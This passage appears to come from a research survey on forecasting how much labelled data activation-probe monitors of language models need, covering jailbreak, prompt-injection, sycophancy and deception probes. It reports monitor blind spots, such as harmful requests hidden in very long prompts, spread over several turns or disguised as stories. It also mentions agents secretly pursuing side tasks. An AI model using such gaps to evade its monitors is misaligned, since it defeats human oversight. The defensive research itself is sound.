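Jain and colleagues repeated the CIFAR experiments with their own training procedure and choice of images. The power law's error fell from 39 points to 0.9 on CIFAR-10, and from about 34 to 4.0 on CIFAR-100. The arctan had been more accurate than the power law in the original experiments, but in the repeat it was less accurate on both datasets, with an error of 19.4 points on CIFAR-100. A team therefore can't rely on a published ranking to choose its formula, even when the ranking comes from the same dataset.

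## Can the learning curves of activation probes be predicted?

The learning curves of activation probes are partly predictable. Formulas fitted to small language models usually predict a probe's error on a larger model to within a few hundredths. Solving the same formulas for the number of labels gives much rougher estimates, often off by a factor of two or more. Nearly all the direct evidence comes from Wu and Wei, who measured probe learning curves on 20 language models and six tasks with up to a million labels.

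### Why public datasets could not show the curve

Wu and Wei first trained probes on 26 public safety datasets. For 14 of these, they also trained a classifier that saw only which words and word pairs a text contained. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00 across the datasets, so the wording alone revealed much about the labels.

The probes' curves started close to their maximum. With only 32 labels, probes on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had an AUROC of at least 0.90 on half of the 14 datasets. The curves also ended early, because none of these datasets had 100,000 training examples. Such a curve shows little of how much labels improve a probe, and one can't tell from it whether the task is easy or the probe has found a shortcut in the wording.

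### Six datasets of nearly identical pairs

They then built six datasets, each with at least a million training examples. The examples come in minimal pairs, meaning two texts that differ only in the words that determine the label.

| Task | What the two texts share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | A subject and a sentence template, such as "Bruce Darnell served in ..." | The object, here the United States Army (true) or Marine Corps (false) |
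| Sycophancy | The user's phrasing and the assistant's agreement | Whether the user's claim is true |
| Policy violation | A request, usually with a model's response | The policy clause shown with it, which the content does or does not violate |
| General harm | Much of the wording of a request | The words that make it harmful |
| Jailbreak | A wrapper meant to get around a model's safeguards, and a refusal | The request inside the wrapper |
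| Prompt injection | Data that an agent reads, such as an email, and a refusal | The request hidden in the data |

Label quality varies. The truth labels come from a table of facts. The policy-violation labels come from a mix of human votes, listed categories and judgements by language models, and are probably noisier. For general harm, Anthropic's model Claude wrote the pairs from requests in 31 public collections. In a separate check, a model flagged 5.26% of these pairs as possibly mislabelled, and Wu and Wei left them in.

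A million labels also contain fewer than a million independent examples. The sycophancy dataset presents each of its 71,708 pairs of facts in ten formats, and the jailbreak and prompt-injection datasets put each pair of requests into several wrappers. Late in these curves, many new labels repeat an earlier fact or request in another form, so the curves may understate how much labels for new facts or requests would help.

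The truth test is demanding in another way, because its facts come from different relations than the training facts. For example, a probe may have to judge claims about who is married to whom without having trained on any about marriage.

Harmful and harmless requests in real traffic usually differ by more than a few words, so a deployed probe may need fewer labels than one trained on these datasets. It will also have to classify kinds of text that the test sets lack. The datasets are therefore better for studying the shape of the learning curve than for deciding how many labels to collect.

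### Two probe designs

The 20 models are base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. They belong to five families: Qwen2.5 (seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 (four each), Ministral-3 (three) and OLMo-3 (two).

The last-token probe is the logistic regression described earlier. It reads one layer at the last token of the prompt.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) developed the streaming probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* to detect harmful content while a model is still writing its answer. At each token, the probe joins the activations of all layers into one list and computes a weighted sum as that token's score. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model (7B), it has 100,352 weights, compared with 3,584 for the last-token probe. Training averages the scores over windows of 16 tokens, because otherwise a single odd token could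 flag a whole text. The text's final score is its highest smoothed score.

### How the floor falls with model size

Larger models have lower floors. Wu and Wei describe this with a power law:

E(N) = A·N^(−α).

N is the model's size in billions of parameters, A is the floor for a model with one billion parameters, and α sets how quickly the floor falls as models grow. For the streaming probe on truth, the Qwen2.5 models give A = 0.147 and α = 0.216. Each doubling of model size therefore multiplies the floor by 2^(−0.216), or 0.86, and halving the floor takes a model about 25 times as large. For general harm, α is 0.412, so a model 5.4 times as large halves the floor.

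Error fell with model size for both probe designs in every combination of task and model family. The law includes no lower limit on error. When Wu and Wei fitted two other formulas that allow for one, the limit was zero on five of the six tasks and at most 0.002 on the sixth.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) provided earlier evidence of such a trend. It used probes to detect whether a model represents that someone is testing it, and reported that the probes' AUROC rose with model size along a power law in four model families. AUROC can't exceed 1, so a power law in AUROC has to stop holding at some size, whereas a power law in the error can continue.

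The "floor" in the size law is in practice the error with a million labels, when some curves may still have been falling. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, truth error fell to 0.20 with 310,000 labels and to about 0.18 with a million.

### How labels bring the error down to the floor

The label law describes the rest of the learning curve. With n labels, the error is

E(N, n) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N))/(1 + n·√N/B).

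This is the Hill curve with a steepness of 1. It falls from 0.5 to the floor E(N), and the denominator determines how much of that improvement remains. The half-gain size is B/√N, where the denominator equals 2. B is therefore the half-gain size for a model with one billion parameters, and it is the same for all models in a family.

Because of the square root, a model four times as large reaches half its improvement with half as many labels. The square root comes from fitting each Qwen2.5 model separately. Their half-gain sizes on truth were 8,177 labels for 0.5B, 2,036 for 1.5B, 975 for 3B, 2,132 for 7B, 846 for 14B, 1,356 for 32B and 243 for 72B. On log-log axes, the best line through these uneven sizes has a slope of −0.51, with a standard error of 0.15.

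The best exponent differs on other data. For the same probe on truth, it was 0.64 on Qwen3.5 and 0.11 on Ministral-3. For policy violation on Qwen2.5, it was 0.12, so a model four times as large has a half-gain size only 15% smaller. Still, forecasts that used the square root did about as well as those that used an exponent fitted to each case.

Wu and Wei compared six functions to choose the shape of the label law. Each function gives the share of the available improvement that a probe has made after n labels. They fitted each one to the streaming probe's curves in ten settings (truth in each of the five families, and the other five tasks on Qwen2.5), with separate constants for each model. The table shows the root-mean-square difference between fitted and measured probe error.

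| Function | Constants per model | Miss on truth, Qwen2.5 | Median miss, ten settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill, n/(n + h) | 1 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| Exponential, 1 − e^(−n/h) | 1 | 0.028 | 0.030 |
| Hyperbolic tangent, tanh(n/h) | 1 | 0.032 | 0.034 |
| Logarithm, ln(1 + n/h)/ln(1 + 10⁶/h) | 1 | 0.065 | 0.068 |
| Hill with steepness, n^g/(n^g + h^g) | 2 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| Weibull, 1 − e^(−(n/h)^g) | 2 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

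Among the functions with one constant, the Hill curve fitted best in nine of the ten settings and the exponential in the tenth, sycophancy. The comparison measures how well each function matches the points it was fitted to. The floors for all six functions also came from the size law, so the comparison doesn't test how well the floor could be estimated by fitting any of them to a partial curve.

### The steepness constant

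The last-token probe improves more gradually than the label law predicts, so its version of the law lets the Hill curve's steepness, g, differ from 1. The denominator becomes 1 + (n·√N/B)^g. For truth on Qwen2.5, g is 0.61, and the probe needs 37 times the half-gain size to make 90% of its improvement. With g = 1, it would need nine times the half-gain size.

Wu and Wei keep g at 1 for the streaming probe because freeing it barely improved most of the fits. But the best value was 0.42 on general harm and 0.37 on prompt injection. Fixing g at 1 raised the typical miss on general harm from 0.012 to 0.040, and it changed the predicted number of labels much more. For the 7B model and a target error of 0.05, the measured requirement was 19,000 labels, while the law gives about 15,600 with g = 0.42 and about 690 with g = 1.

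### From the law to a number of labels

Inverting the label law gives the data requirement for a target error E*:

n = (B/√N)·(0.5 − E*)/(E* − E(N)).

For example, the streaming probe on truth with Qwen2.5 has A = 0.147, α = 0.216 and B = 3,427. The 7B model has 7.62 billion parameters, so its floor is 0.147·7.62^(−0.216) = 0.095 and its half-gain size is 3,427/√7.62, or about 1,240 labels. For a target of 0.15, the law predicts 1,240 × 0.35/0.055, or about 7,900 labels, but the measured curve reached 0.15 at 16,000.

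For a target of 0.10, the gap between target and floor shrinks to 0.005 and the law predicts a need for about 95,500 labels, but in the experiment a million were not enough. The prediction was much closer for the 14B model. Its predicted floor is 0.082, and the law gives about 20,000 labels for the same target, compared with 17,000 measured.

The next table does the same for all seven models. The measured numbers are the label counts at which Wu and Wei's learning curves cross each target, and a dash means the curve did not reach the target with a million labels.

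| Model | 0.20, law | 0.20, measured | 0.15, law | 0.15, measured | 0.10, law | 0.10, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 52,000 | 310,000 | never | – | never | – |
| 1.5B | 13,000 | 11,000 | 60,000 | 200,000 | never | – |
| 3B | 6,900 | 3,100 | 20,000 | 8,500 | never | – |
| 7B | 3,500 | 6,200 | 7,900 | 16,000 | 95,500 | – |
| 14B | 2,300 | 2,100 | 4,600 | 3,700 | 20,000 | 17,000 |
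| 32B | 1,400 | 4,700 | 2,600 | 6,800 | 7,800 | 9,900 |
| 72B | 850 | 480 | 1,500 | 790 | 3,800 | 2,900 |

The law estimates nine of the 16 requirements that the experiment could measure to within a factor of two. Its largest error is on the smallest model, where it gives a sixth of the labels needed. Its constants were fitted to these same curves, so a forecast made without them is likely to be less accurate.

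Most of the error in the 7B model's forecast at 0.15 comes from its half-gain size, which is 2,132 labels on the model's own curve but 1,240 under the law. Using 2,132 raises the estimate to 13,500. Under the law, label requirements fall smoothly as models grow, but the 7B model needed twice as many labels as the 3B model to reach 0.15, and the 32B model needed more than the 14B model.

The size law is better at predicting which targets are out of reach. Wu and Wei tested two targets, 0.15 and 0.10, for each pairing of the seven models and six tasks. In 80 of the 84 cases, the floor correctly indicated whether a million labels would be enough. The 7B truth probe at 0.10 was one of the four exceptions. This test also uses floors fitted to the curves it checks, and many of the targets were far from the floor, where a small error in the floor wouldn't change the result.

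### Forecasts outside the fitted data

Wu and Wei also made real forecasts. In most, they fitted the laws to the smallest models in a family (at least three) and predicted the error on a larger one. In others, they fitted the laws to training sets of up to 100,000 labels and predicted the error with a million.

| Forecast | Number of predictions | Within 0.02 of the measured error | Median miss |
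|---|---|---|---|
| Next larger model, most labels | 72 | 72% | 0.011 |
| Next larger model, whole curve | 702 | 47% | 0.021 |
| 32B and 72B from 0.5B to 7B, streaming probe, whole curve | 120 | 46% | 0.023 |
| 32B and 72B from 0.5B to 7B, last-token probe, whole curve | 94 | 40% | 0.023 |
| From 100,000 to a million labels, streaming probe | 42 | 52% | 0.019 |
| From 100,000 to a million labels, last-token probe | 21 | 76% | 0.008 |

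The forecasts were most accurate for the next larger model with the most labels, where 97% were within 0.05 of the actual value. They also improved as the fit included more models. On Qwen2.5, 7 of 12 such forecasts were within 0.02 when the fit used three model sizes, and 10 of 12 were when it used six.

Neighbouring model sizes often have similar errors, so repeating the error of the largest model in the fit is a strong baseline. Its predictions had a median relative error of 26%, compared with 19% for the size law. The size law's predictions were within 25% of the measured error in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for the baseline.

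The law's advantage is clearer in predictions further ahead. Wu and Wei fitted the three smallest Qwen2.5 models and predicted the four larger ones. On the 7B model, the law and the baseline were both within 0.02 in 64% of cases. On the 72B model, the law was within 0.02 in 73% of cases and the baseline in 18%. For the whole curves of the 32B and 72B models, the shares were 39% for the law and 9% for the baseline.

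The forecasts over labels are most like the problem facing a team with a partial curve, but they are harder to judge. For truth on the 7B model, the label law predicts that the error will fall by less than 0.005 between 100,000 and a million labels. A typical miss is 0.019, about four times that improvement. Wu and Wei don't compare the law with a baseline that assumes the error stays the same after 100,000 labels, so the test doesn't show whether the law is better than that baseline.

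Predicting a probe's error to within 0.02 can also leave it very uncertain how many labels are needed. On the fitted 7B truth curve, reaching an error of 0.12 takes about 19,000 labels. If the true curve is 0.02 higher everywhere, it takes 95,500, and if it is 0.02 lower, it takes 9,900.

Wu and Wei seldom compare a forecast number of labels with a measured one. They give one forecast in an example of choosing between more labels and a larger model, a decision they then tested in 45 cases. From the four smallest Qwen2.5 models with up to 10,000 labels each, the laws predicted that the 7B model would reach a truth error of 0.13 with 14,900 labels. In their measurements, it needed 16,000 labels to reach even the higher error of 0.15.

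### Where the curves of the two designs cross

The last-token probe does better than the streaming probe when there are few labels, but worse when there are many. When probing the 72B model for truth, the last-token probe's AUROC was higher by up to 0.28 at 32 labels. The streaming probe first scored higher at 10,000 labels on the three largest Qwen2.5 models and at about 32,000 on the four smaller ones. With a million labels, its AUROC was 0.08 higher on the smallest model and less than 0.005 higher on the two largest.

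A likely reason is the number of weights. On the 72B model, the streaming probe has 655,360 weights and the last-token probe has 8,192, so a few dozen labels leave far more of the streaming probe's weights undetermined. In a smaller experiment, the learning curves of probes on a single layer crossed in a similar way. A probe that read only the last token was best with 100 labels, while one that also learned how heavily to count each of the last 64 tokens was better with 10,000.

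The laws, fitted to the five Qwen2.5 models up to 14B, predicted that the two truth curves for the 32B model would cross at 9,300 labels. The measured curves crossed at 9,100. This was easier than most forecasts of label counts, because the two curves cross well before either is flat.

Wu and Wei then drew 200 combinations of model, task and number of labels at random. Choosing by the laws gave the better design, or one within 0.005 of it, in 82% of them. A fixed rule of using the last-token probe below 10,000 labels and the streaming probe above that did so in 68%. When the laws led to the worse design, its error was only 0.006 higher on average. Inaccuracy in the laws does less harm when choosing a design than when setting a labelling budget, because the choice matters least where the two curves are close together.

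### How much the constants vary

A team can't estimate α from two or three neighbouring model sizes. On Qwen2.5 truth with the streaming probe, pairs of adjacent sizes gave values from −0.08 to 0.57, and groups of three gave 0.10 to 0.28. Going from a 7B to a 72B model would multiply the floor by 0.79 if α were 0.10 and by 0.53 if it were 0.28. Estimates from four sizes spanning about a factor of ten settled between 0.17 and 0.25, but only three of the five families have four sizes.

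A team also cannot use the constants from another model family. On truth, the half-gain size for a model with 8 billion parameters would be about 140 labels in the Qwen3.5 family, 440 in Gemma-4, 510 in Ministral-3, 1,000 in OLMo-3 and 1,200 in Qwen2.5.

The differences between tasks are larger still. The table gives the measured number of labels the streaming probe needed to reach an error of 0.10 on some of the Qwen2.5 models. A dash again means a million labels were not enough.

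| Task | 0.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 560,000 | 1,400 | 920 | 460 | 120 |
| Sycophancy | – | 2,800 | 3,000 | 2,100 | 780 |
| Prompt injection | – | 15,000 | 8,200 | 5,300 | 1,300 |
| Policy violation | – | 410,000 | 220,000 | 150,000 | 88,000 |
| Jailbreak | – | – | – | 96,000 | 20,000 |
| Truth | – | – | – | 17,000 | 2,900 |

On the 72B model, probes for policy violation needed more than 700 times as many labels as probes for general harm. A team therefore has to measure a few learning curves on its own task before the laws are useful.

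Parameter count also only roughly predicts a probe's error. During OLMo-3 7B's training, its truth error with a million labels fell from 0.286 to 0.111, although its size stayed the same. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so either the total or the active count could go into the size law. One Qwen3.5 model has 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. Its truth error was 0.044, while the size law gives 0.028 for the total count and 0.089 for the active count.

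### From base models to instruction-tuned models

Deployed monitors usually read models further trained to follow instructions and hold conversations. Wu and Wei tested whether the laws fitted to base models also predict probe error on such models, using the last-token probe on truth, the instruction-tuned versions of all seven Qwen2.5 models and up to 100,000 labels. The laws overestimated the error at all 56 measured points, by 0.084 on average.

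B fell from 281 for the base models to 16 for the instruction-tuned models, which puts the half-gain size of every instruction-tuned model below 32 labels, the smallest training set in the experiment. A team that relied on the base models' constants would have collected far more labels than it needed.

The formulas still worked once Wu and Wei refitted them. When fitted to smaller instruction-tuned models, the size law predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in all four cases, and the label law did so in 24 of 32. Predictions that simply repeated the previous model's error were within 0.02 in two of the four cases and 13 of the 32.

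But further training a model doesn't always help a probe. On two models with 27 billion parameters, from the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 families, the truth error was about 0.005 higher than the Qwen3.5 base models would suggest. *Represented but misread* (2026) trained probes to detect a text's authorship from activations at the last position. In four of six model families, the probes did worse on at least one collection of texts after the model was trained further, even when new probes were trained on the new version.

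Performance can drop more when probes face unfamiliar cases. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on several kinds of true and false statements and tested them on sycophantic lies. On two Llama models, the probes' AUROC was 0.74 before the further training and about 0.6 after it. Since the error can rise or fall, a team monitoring an instruction-tuned model should fit the laws to instruction-tuned models from the same family, on its own task.

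## Why do some probes need far more data than others?

Wu and Wei's label law needs new constants for every task, and it doesn't explain why one task takes hundreds of times as many labels as another. Much of the difference seems to come from coverage, which is how much training on one kind of example helps a probe with the other kinds it will be used on. For example, a probe trained on surgical notes to recognise danger may also recognise it in an AI agent's tool calls, but training on needless refusals may not help a probe recognise replies that answer the wrong question at all.

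### Three concepts, fourteen tests

The best evidence comes from the Checkervarty study that included the falling instruction-probe curve. It compares probes for whether a conversation is high-stakes, whether a reply is harmful, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. A conversation is high-stakes if something serious could go wrong in the situation it describes, and a reply is harmful if it could lead to someone getting hurt.

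Checkervarty tested the high-stakes and harmful probes on four collections of conversations each and the instruction probes on six. The collections contained 6,462 conversations in total. In nine of the ten collections about replies, a good and a bad reply follow the same user message, so a probe can't succeed by recognising the topic. Four language models wrote the training data, and the probes read the activations of four others, which had 1 to 27 billion parameters. The training sets ranged from 10 to 590 examples.

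The median half-gain size was 22 examples for both the high-stakes and harmful probes, and 164 for the instruction probes. On Gemma-3-27B, with the detailed prompt, which describes the test conversations, cutting the training set from 590 to 80 examples lowered AUROC by at most 0.024 for the high-stakes probes, at most 0.055 for the harmful probes, and between 0.076 and 0.208 for the instruction probes.

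The instruction task is not harder in itself. When Checkervarty trained the same type of probe on part of each test collection and scored it on the rest, the average AUROC was about 0.98 for all three concepts.

Checkervarty then used 383 fitted curves to split the variation in the logarithm of the half-gain size among its possible sources. The test collection accounted for 42% to 45% of the variation, mostly because of the concept it belonged to. The model that wrote the data, the model the probe read and the detail of the prompt together accounted for less than 10%. About half of the variation came from none of these sources, and a little under half of that was due to chance in which examples were drawn.

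The choice of writer mattered more for the instruction probes. It accounted for 22% to 25% of the variation among their 144 curves, slightly more than the test collection did.

### How much data a single kind needs

The instruction probes faced six test collections and the others only four, so they may have needed more data simply because they had more kinds of conversation to learn. Checkervarty tested this by sorting the training examples into kinds, one for each test collection. The six instruction kinds are:

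- refusing a harmless question
- giving a stereotyped answer instead of the one the context supports
- answering from an outdated document
- contradicting a source the user supplied
- embellishing a text
- repeating the answer to an earlier question

Each test collection then had three learning curves. The probe trained only on examples of the same kind as the test for the own-kind curve, on all kinds together for the mixed curve, and on every kind except the test's for the leave-one-kind-out curve.

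The ratio R is the half-gain size of the mixed curve divided by that of the own-kind curve. Suppose a probe makes half its improvement with 10 examples of the right kind, and the training set contains six equally common kinds. If the other five kinds don't help, the probe needs 60 mixed examples to get 10 of the right kind, and R is 6. If all six kinds help equally, it needs only 10 mixed examples, and R is 1. The leave-one-kind-out curve shows how much of the improvement the other kinds can produce by themselves.

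Checkervarty ran the test on synthetic examples and again on real ones from the same sources as the test collections. The table gives medians.

| Concept | Examples | Own-kind half-gain size | Mixed half-gain size | Share of the gain without the test's own kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | Synthetic | 7 | 8 | 95% |
| High-stakes | Real | 12 | 16 | 95% |
| Harmful | Synthetic | 7 | 18 | 90% |
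| Harmful | Real | 9 | 20 | 76% |
| Instruction | Synthetic | 11 | 117 | 67% |
| Instruction | Real | 17 | 75 | 51% |

For any of the concepts, a probe typically needs only 7 to 17 examples to learn a single kind of conversation. With synthetic data, the instruction probes needed about 1.6 times as many examples as the others when the examples all came from the kind of conversation being tested, but nearly ten times as many when the examples came from a mix of kinds. On a logarithmic scale, poor coverage accounts for 79% of the gap between instruction and the other two concepts with synthetic data, and 66% with real examples. Leaving out any single test collection puts the figure for real examples between 53% and 77%.

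The number of kinds therefore doesn't fully explain the difference. The four high-stakes kinds (chatbot conversations, clinical documents, doctor-patient dialogues and agents calling tools) look very different, yet examples of one can largely replace examples of another. The instruction kinds are mostly not interchangeable in this way. A probe trained on real examples of needless refusal did little better than chance on the other five instruction collections, probably because it had learned to detect refusals instead of disobedience.

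It is hard to tell in advance whether kinds will replace one another. For each kind, Checkervarty took the direction in activation space between the average positive and the average negative example. The directions for different kinds differed by about the same amount under all three concepts, even though the kinds replaced one another under only some of them. None of 118 measurements on the test collections predicted the half-gain size better than knowing the concept did. Needless refusal was the easiest collection by every measure of difficulty, but it had the third-largest half-gain size of the fourteen.

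### Estimating the multiplier from transfer

Checkervarty proposes a shortcut that needs no learning curves and no deployment data. A team lists the K kinds of conversation that a concept covers, generates examples of each, trains a probe on one kind and scores it on the others. The resulting AUROC is the transfer score T. The estimate of R is then

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T).

The formula gives 1 when transfer is perfect (T = 1) and K when transfer is no better than chance (T = 0.5). It assumes a straight line between these two points, so it has no constants to fit.

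For high-stakes with synthetic data, K is 4 and T is 0.98, so the estimate is 1 + 2 × 3 × 0.02, or 1.12. For instruction, K is 6 and T is 0.80, so the estimate is 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.20, or 3.0. The table compares the estimates with the measured ratios, which are medians of R over the test collections and so differ from the ratios of the medians in the previous table.

| Concept | Examples | T | Estimated R | Measured R |
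|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | Synthetic | 0.98 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| High-stakes | Real | 0.87 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Harmful | Synthetic | 0.86 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Harmful | Real | 0.75 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Instruction | Synthetic | 0.80 | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| Instruction | Real | 0.59 | 5.1 | 4.7 |

The formula ranks the concepts correctly, but within a concept, T does not show which collections need the most data. For single test collections with real examples, the formula's estimate was within a factor of two of the measured ratio in 12 of 14 cases and within a factor of three in 13. With synthetic examples, it was within a factor of two in 8 of 13 cases and within a factor of three in 10. The largest error was for the collection of replies that repeat an earlier answer, where the formula gave 3.1 and the measured ratio was 32. Dilution among six kinds can't raise the ratio above 6, so either the probe learned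 something misleading from the other kinds or the measurement was badly off.

To estimate how many examples it needs, the team multiplies R by the own-kind half-gain size. For high-stakes with synthetic data, this gives 7 × 1.12, or about 8, which matches the measured number. For instruction, it gives 11 × 3.0, or 33, but the measured number was 117, so a team relying on its synthetic data alone would have planned for less than a third of the examples it needed.

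These numbers are also only the examples needed for half of the improvement. On a Hill curve with a steepness of 1, reaching 90% of the improvement takes nine times as many. That would be about 70 examples for high-stakes and 1,050 for instruction, which fits the high-stakes curves flattening early and the instruction curves still rising at 590 examples.

The half-gain sizes are uncertain because each fit estimates four constants from as few as five training-set sizes. On 143 of the 424 curves with a measurable gain, the 95% interval for the half-gain size spanned more than a factor of ten. The same was true of 47 of the 99 curves still rising at 590 examples, whose plateaus are hard to estimate. Another 68 curves were too flat to have a half-gain size, so the median of 164 excludes them. In 49 of those 68, the probe was trained on instruction data and never did better than chance.

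### When only a few positive examples exist

Checkervarty used equal numbers of positive and negative examples. A team looking for rare misconduct has far more negatives than positives and must decide whether to use them all.

Tyagi and Heimersheim compared balanced training sets with sets that included every available negative example. Their spam probes read the activations of Gemma-2-9B and had 1,750 legitimate emails as negatives, while their honesty probes read those of Llama-3.3-70B and had 340 honest answers. With 1 to 10 positive examples, using all the negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probe designs by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was zero for spam and 0.007 for honesty.

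A simple calculation shows why extra negatives help, but only to a limited extent. Suppose a probe's weights are the difference between the average activations of the two classes. If each activation has variance σ², then with p positives and q negatives the noise in each weight has variance σ²(1/p + 1/q). With five of each, this is 0.4σ². With five positives and 1,750 negatives, it is about 0.2σ², the same as with ten of each. If the classes start at equal size, even unlimited negatives reduce this probe's noise no more than doubling both classes would. A probe that also learns which activations vary for irrelevant reasons could gain more from extra negatives.

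Extra negatives did not clearly help on unfamiliar data. When Tyagi and Heimersheim applied the email probes to spam text messages, training on all the negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 with 1 to 10 positives, but the share of spam caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 3 percentage points.

They also had GPT-4o-mini write new spam emails modelled on the 1 to 10 real ones. Doubling the positives this way raised the average AUROC of the five best designs by 0.026, about as much as doubling the real positives. Increasing the positives tenfold or twentyfold hurt performance on average, especially when there were very few real examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes began to learn the style of the synthetic emails, and they found several near-duplicates among those they read. A design that compares each case with the class averages got much worse, but one that uses a selected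 set of sparse features kept improving even with twenty times as many positives.

In these experiments, the few positives were a random sample from the same collection as the main test, so they probably covered the kinds of positives in that test fairly well. A team's first three cases of real misconduct, however, might all come from one incident. Rewriting them would then give the team more examples of that kind of misconduct but no examples of other kinds.

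### Why some curves flatten at 80 examples and others rise past 100,000

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect statements that a model has reason to believe are false. Their dataset, FIBS, has 28 families of conversations. They trained four probe designs on three large models, using between 3,000 and 152,980 examples, with equal numbers from each family in the smaller sets. They then tested the probes on records of AI agents, some of which were secretly pursuing a side task.

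AUROC rose in all 12 combinations of design and model as the number of examples grew from 39,000 to 153,000, and the 95% interval for the gain excluded zero in nine of them. These probes might seem to need a thousand times as much data as Checkervarty's high-stakes probes, which came close to their plateau with about 80 examples.

Part of the difference comes from how a plateau is defined. Checkervarty considers a curve saturated once no further doubling of the data adds more than 0.01 to AUROC. By that standard, the curves for ten of the 12 combinations had also flattened, since going from 39,000 to 153,000 examples, almost two doublings, added 0.010 or less in total. One of the other two gained 0.175, but Hollinsworth and colleagues had trained only one probe of that design on that model with 39,000 examples, so an unlucky run may have exaggerated the gain.

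Even such small gains can matter, since raising AUROC from 0.980 to 0.987 removes about a third of the probe error.

How well the training data covers the test cases probably explains some of the remaining difference. Checkervarty's detailed prompts described the test conversations, so each synthetic example resembled some of the test cases. About three-quarters of the FIBS examples are existing questions, chats and similar material with an added question about whether the assistant was truthful, but the probe is tested on long records of agents using tools. If the average training example improves the probe only a little on such records, the probe needs many examples.

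The probes also differed in size. The largest FIBS design has more than seven million parameters and gained between 0.004 and 0.026, while the linear design gained between 0.003 and 0.007. The sweep started at 3,000 examples, so it doesn't show how much the probes had already improved with the first hundred.

### Training data unlike deployment

Training data is off-policy if the monitored model did not write it. Most synthetic data is off-policy, and all of FIBS is off-policy for the three models in the data sweep. The sweep shows that off-policy data can keep improving a probe that monitors a model's own actions, but it does not compare this data with examples the model wrote itself.

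Whether off-policy data is good enough seems to depend on the behaviour. Checkervarty cites a 2026 study by Kirch and colleagues, who found that how the training data is produced matters most for behaviours defined by intent and less for those defined by the wording of the response. They concluded that closing the gap to a new domain may take much more varied training data.

Checkervarty's results suggest that unrealistic data mainly lowers the plateau. Own-kind probes levelled off at an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 when trained on real examples and 0.84 to 0.96 when trained on synthetic ones, with instruction the lowest. Adding similar synthetic examples did not close this gap, but better prompts could narrow it. A language model analysed six of the test collections and wrote five prompts for each. The plateaus from these prompts differed by up to 0.23 within a collection, while the half-gain sizes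 differed by less than a factor of 1.2 among prompts that stayed close to the collection.

The gap can be much larger when the training data leaves out a whole type of input. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Nearly all of their 3,175 training examples were short. One design, which takes a weighted average over all tokens, missed about 10% of short attacks and 88% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. After they added long prompts to its training data, it missed 1.3% of the attacks in long prompts.

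Kramár and colleagues did not test whether more short prompts would have helped. It seems unlikely, because the harmless tokens in a very long prompt can drown out the few harmful ones, and short prompts don't train a probe to handle that. A different design solved most of the problem. A probe that scores short windows of text and keeps the highest score missed 3% of the long attacks without training on any, which avoided a 22-fold increase in the resources needed for training. Even with long training prompts, the averaging probe missed 29% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation and 36% of attacks disguised as stories.

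A few examples from the deployment setting can also help a lot. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used conversations written by GPT-4o to train probes that detect high-stakes interactions, then tested them on outside data, including four collections that Checkervarty later reused. Further training on 32 labelled conversations from the test sources improved the probes. With 256 such conversations, probes first trained on the synthetic data still did better than probes trained on the 256 alone, but by a smaller margin.

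In Checkervarty's study, different kinds of training examples were most interchangeable for the high-stakes concept. This may be why synthetic data written for no particular setting stayed useful. Such data might not stay useful for a concept such as instruction-following, where a probe learns little from kinds of examples that differ from those in the test.

### Variety or quantity

Researchers often advise teams to collect more kinds of data instead of more examples of each kind. Checkervarty cites a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, whose truthfulness probes did as well with 10 examples from each dataset as with 800, but kept improving as the researchers added datasets. The coverage test supports this advice for a concept like instruction-following, but suggests that for the high-stakes concept, one kind of conversation can provide most of the benefit.

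Hollinsworth and colleagues tested variety directly by holding the number of training examples fixed and changing the number of families they came from. On the largest Qwen3.5 model with 6,000 examples, using several families instead of one raised AUROC by up to 0.05. With 39,000 examples, using 28 families instead of 14 raised it by at most 0.005. With 3,000 examples, the results varied too much to compare.

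The FIBS families may substitute for one another, as the high-stakes kinds do. But 19 of the 28 use the same format, an existing example followed by a question about honesty, and few resemble an agent's working records. Adding another family of that sort makes the training data more varied but not much closer to the test. Kramár and colleagues, by contrast, added long prompts, the one kind of input their probe was failing on.

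## How does a low false-alarm target change the forecast for a monitor?

A monitor with a low false-alarm target usually needs more data, because it must have a much higher AUROC to catch many harmful cases while flagging only one harmless case in a thousand. The low target also makes the learning curve noisier, because each point depends on the few highest-scoring harmless test cases.

### Why teams fix the false-positive rate

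Almost all the traffic a monitor reads is harmless, so its false-positive rate determines how many users it obstructs and how many flags reviewers have to check. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to block requests for help with chemical, biological and other weapons. Their prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. For a later version, they first set limits on false positives, including at most 0.5% more refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They then chose the thresholds that caught the largest number of harmful cases within those limits. This version raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points. The newer system from Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a month-long trial that ended in January 2026.

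Once a team has fixed the false-positive rate, the vertical axis of its learning curve shows the share of harmful cases the monitor catches, or the share it misses.

### What an AUROC is worth at a 0.1% false-positive rate

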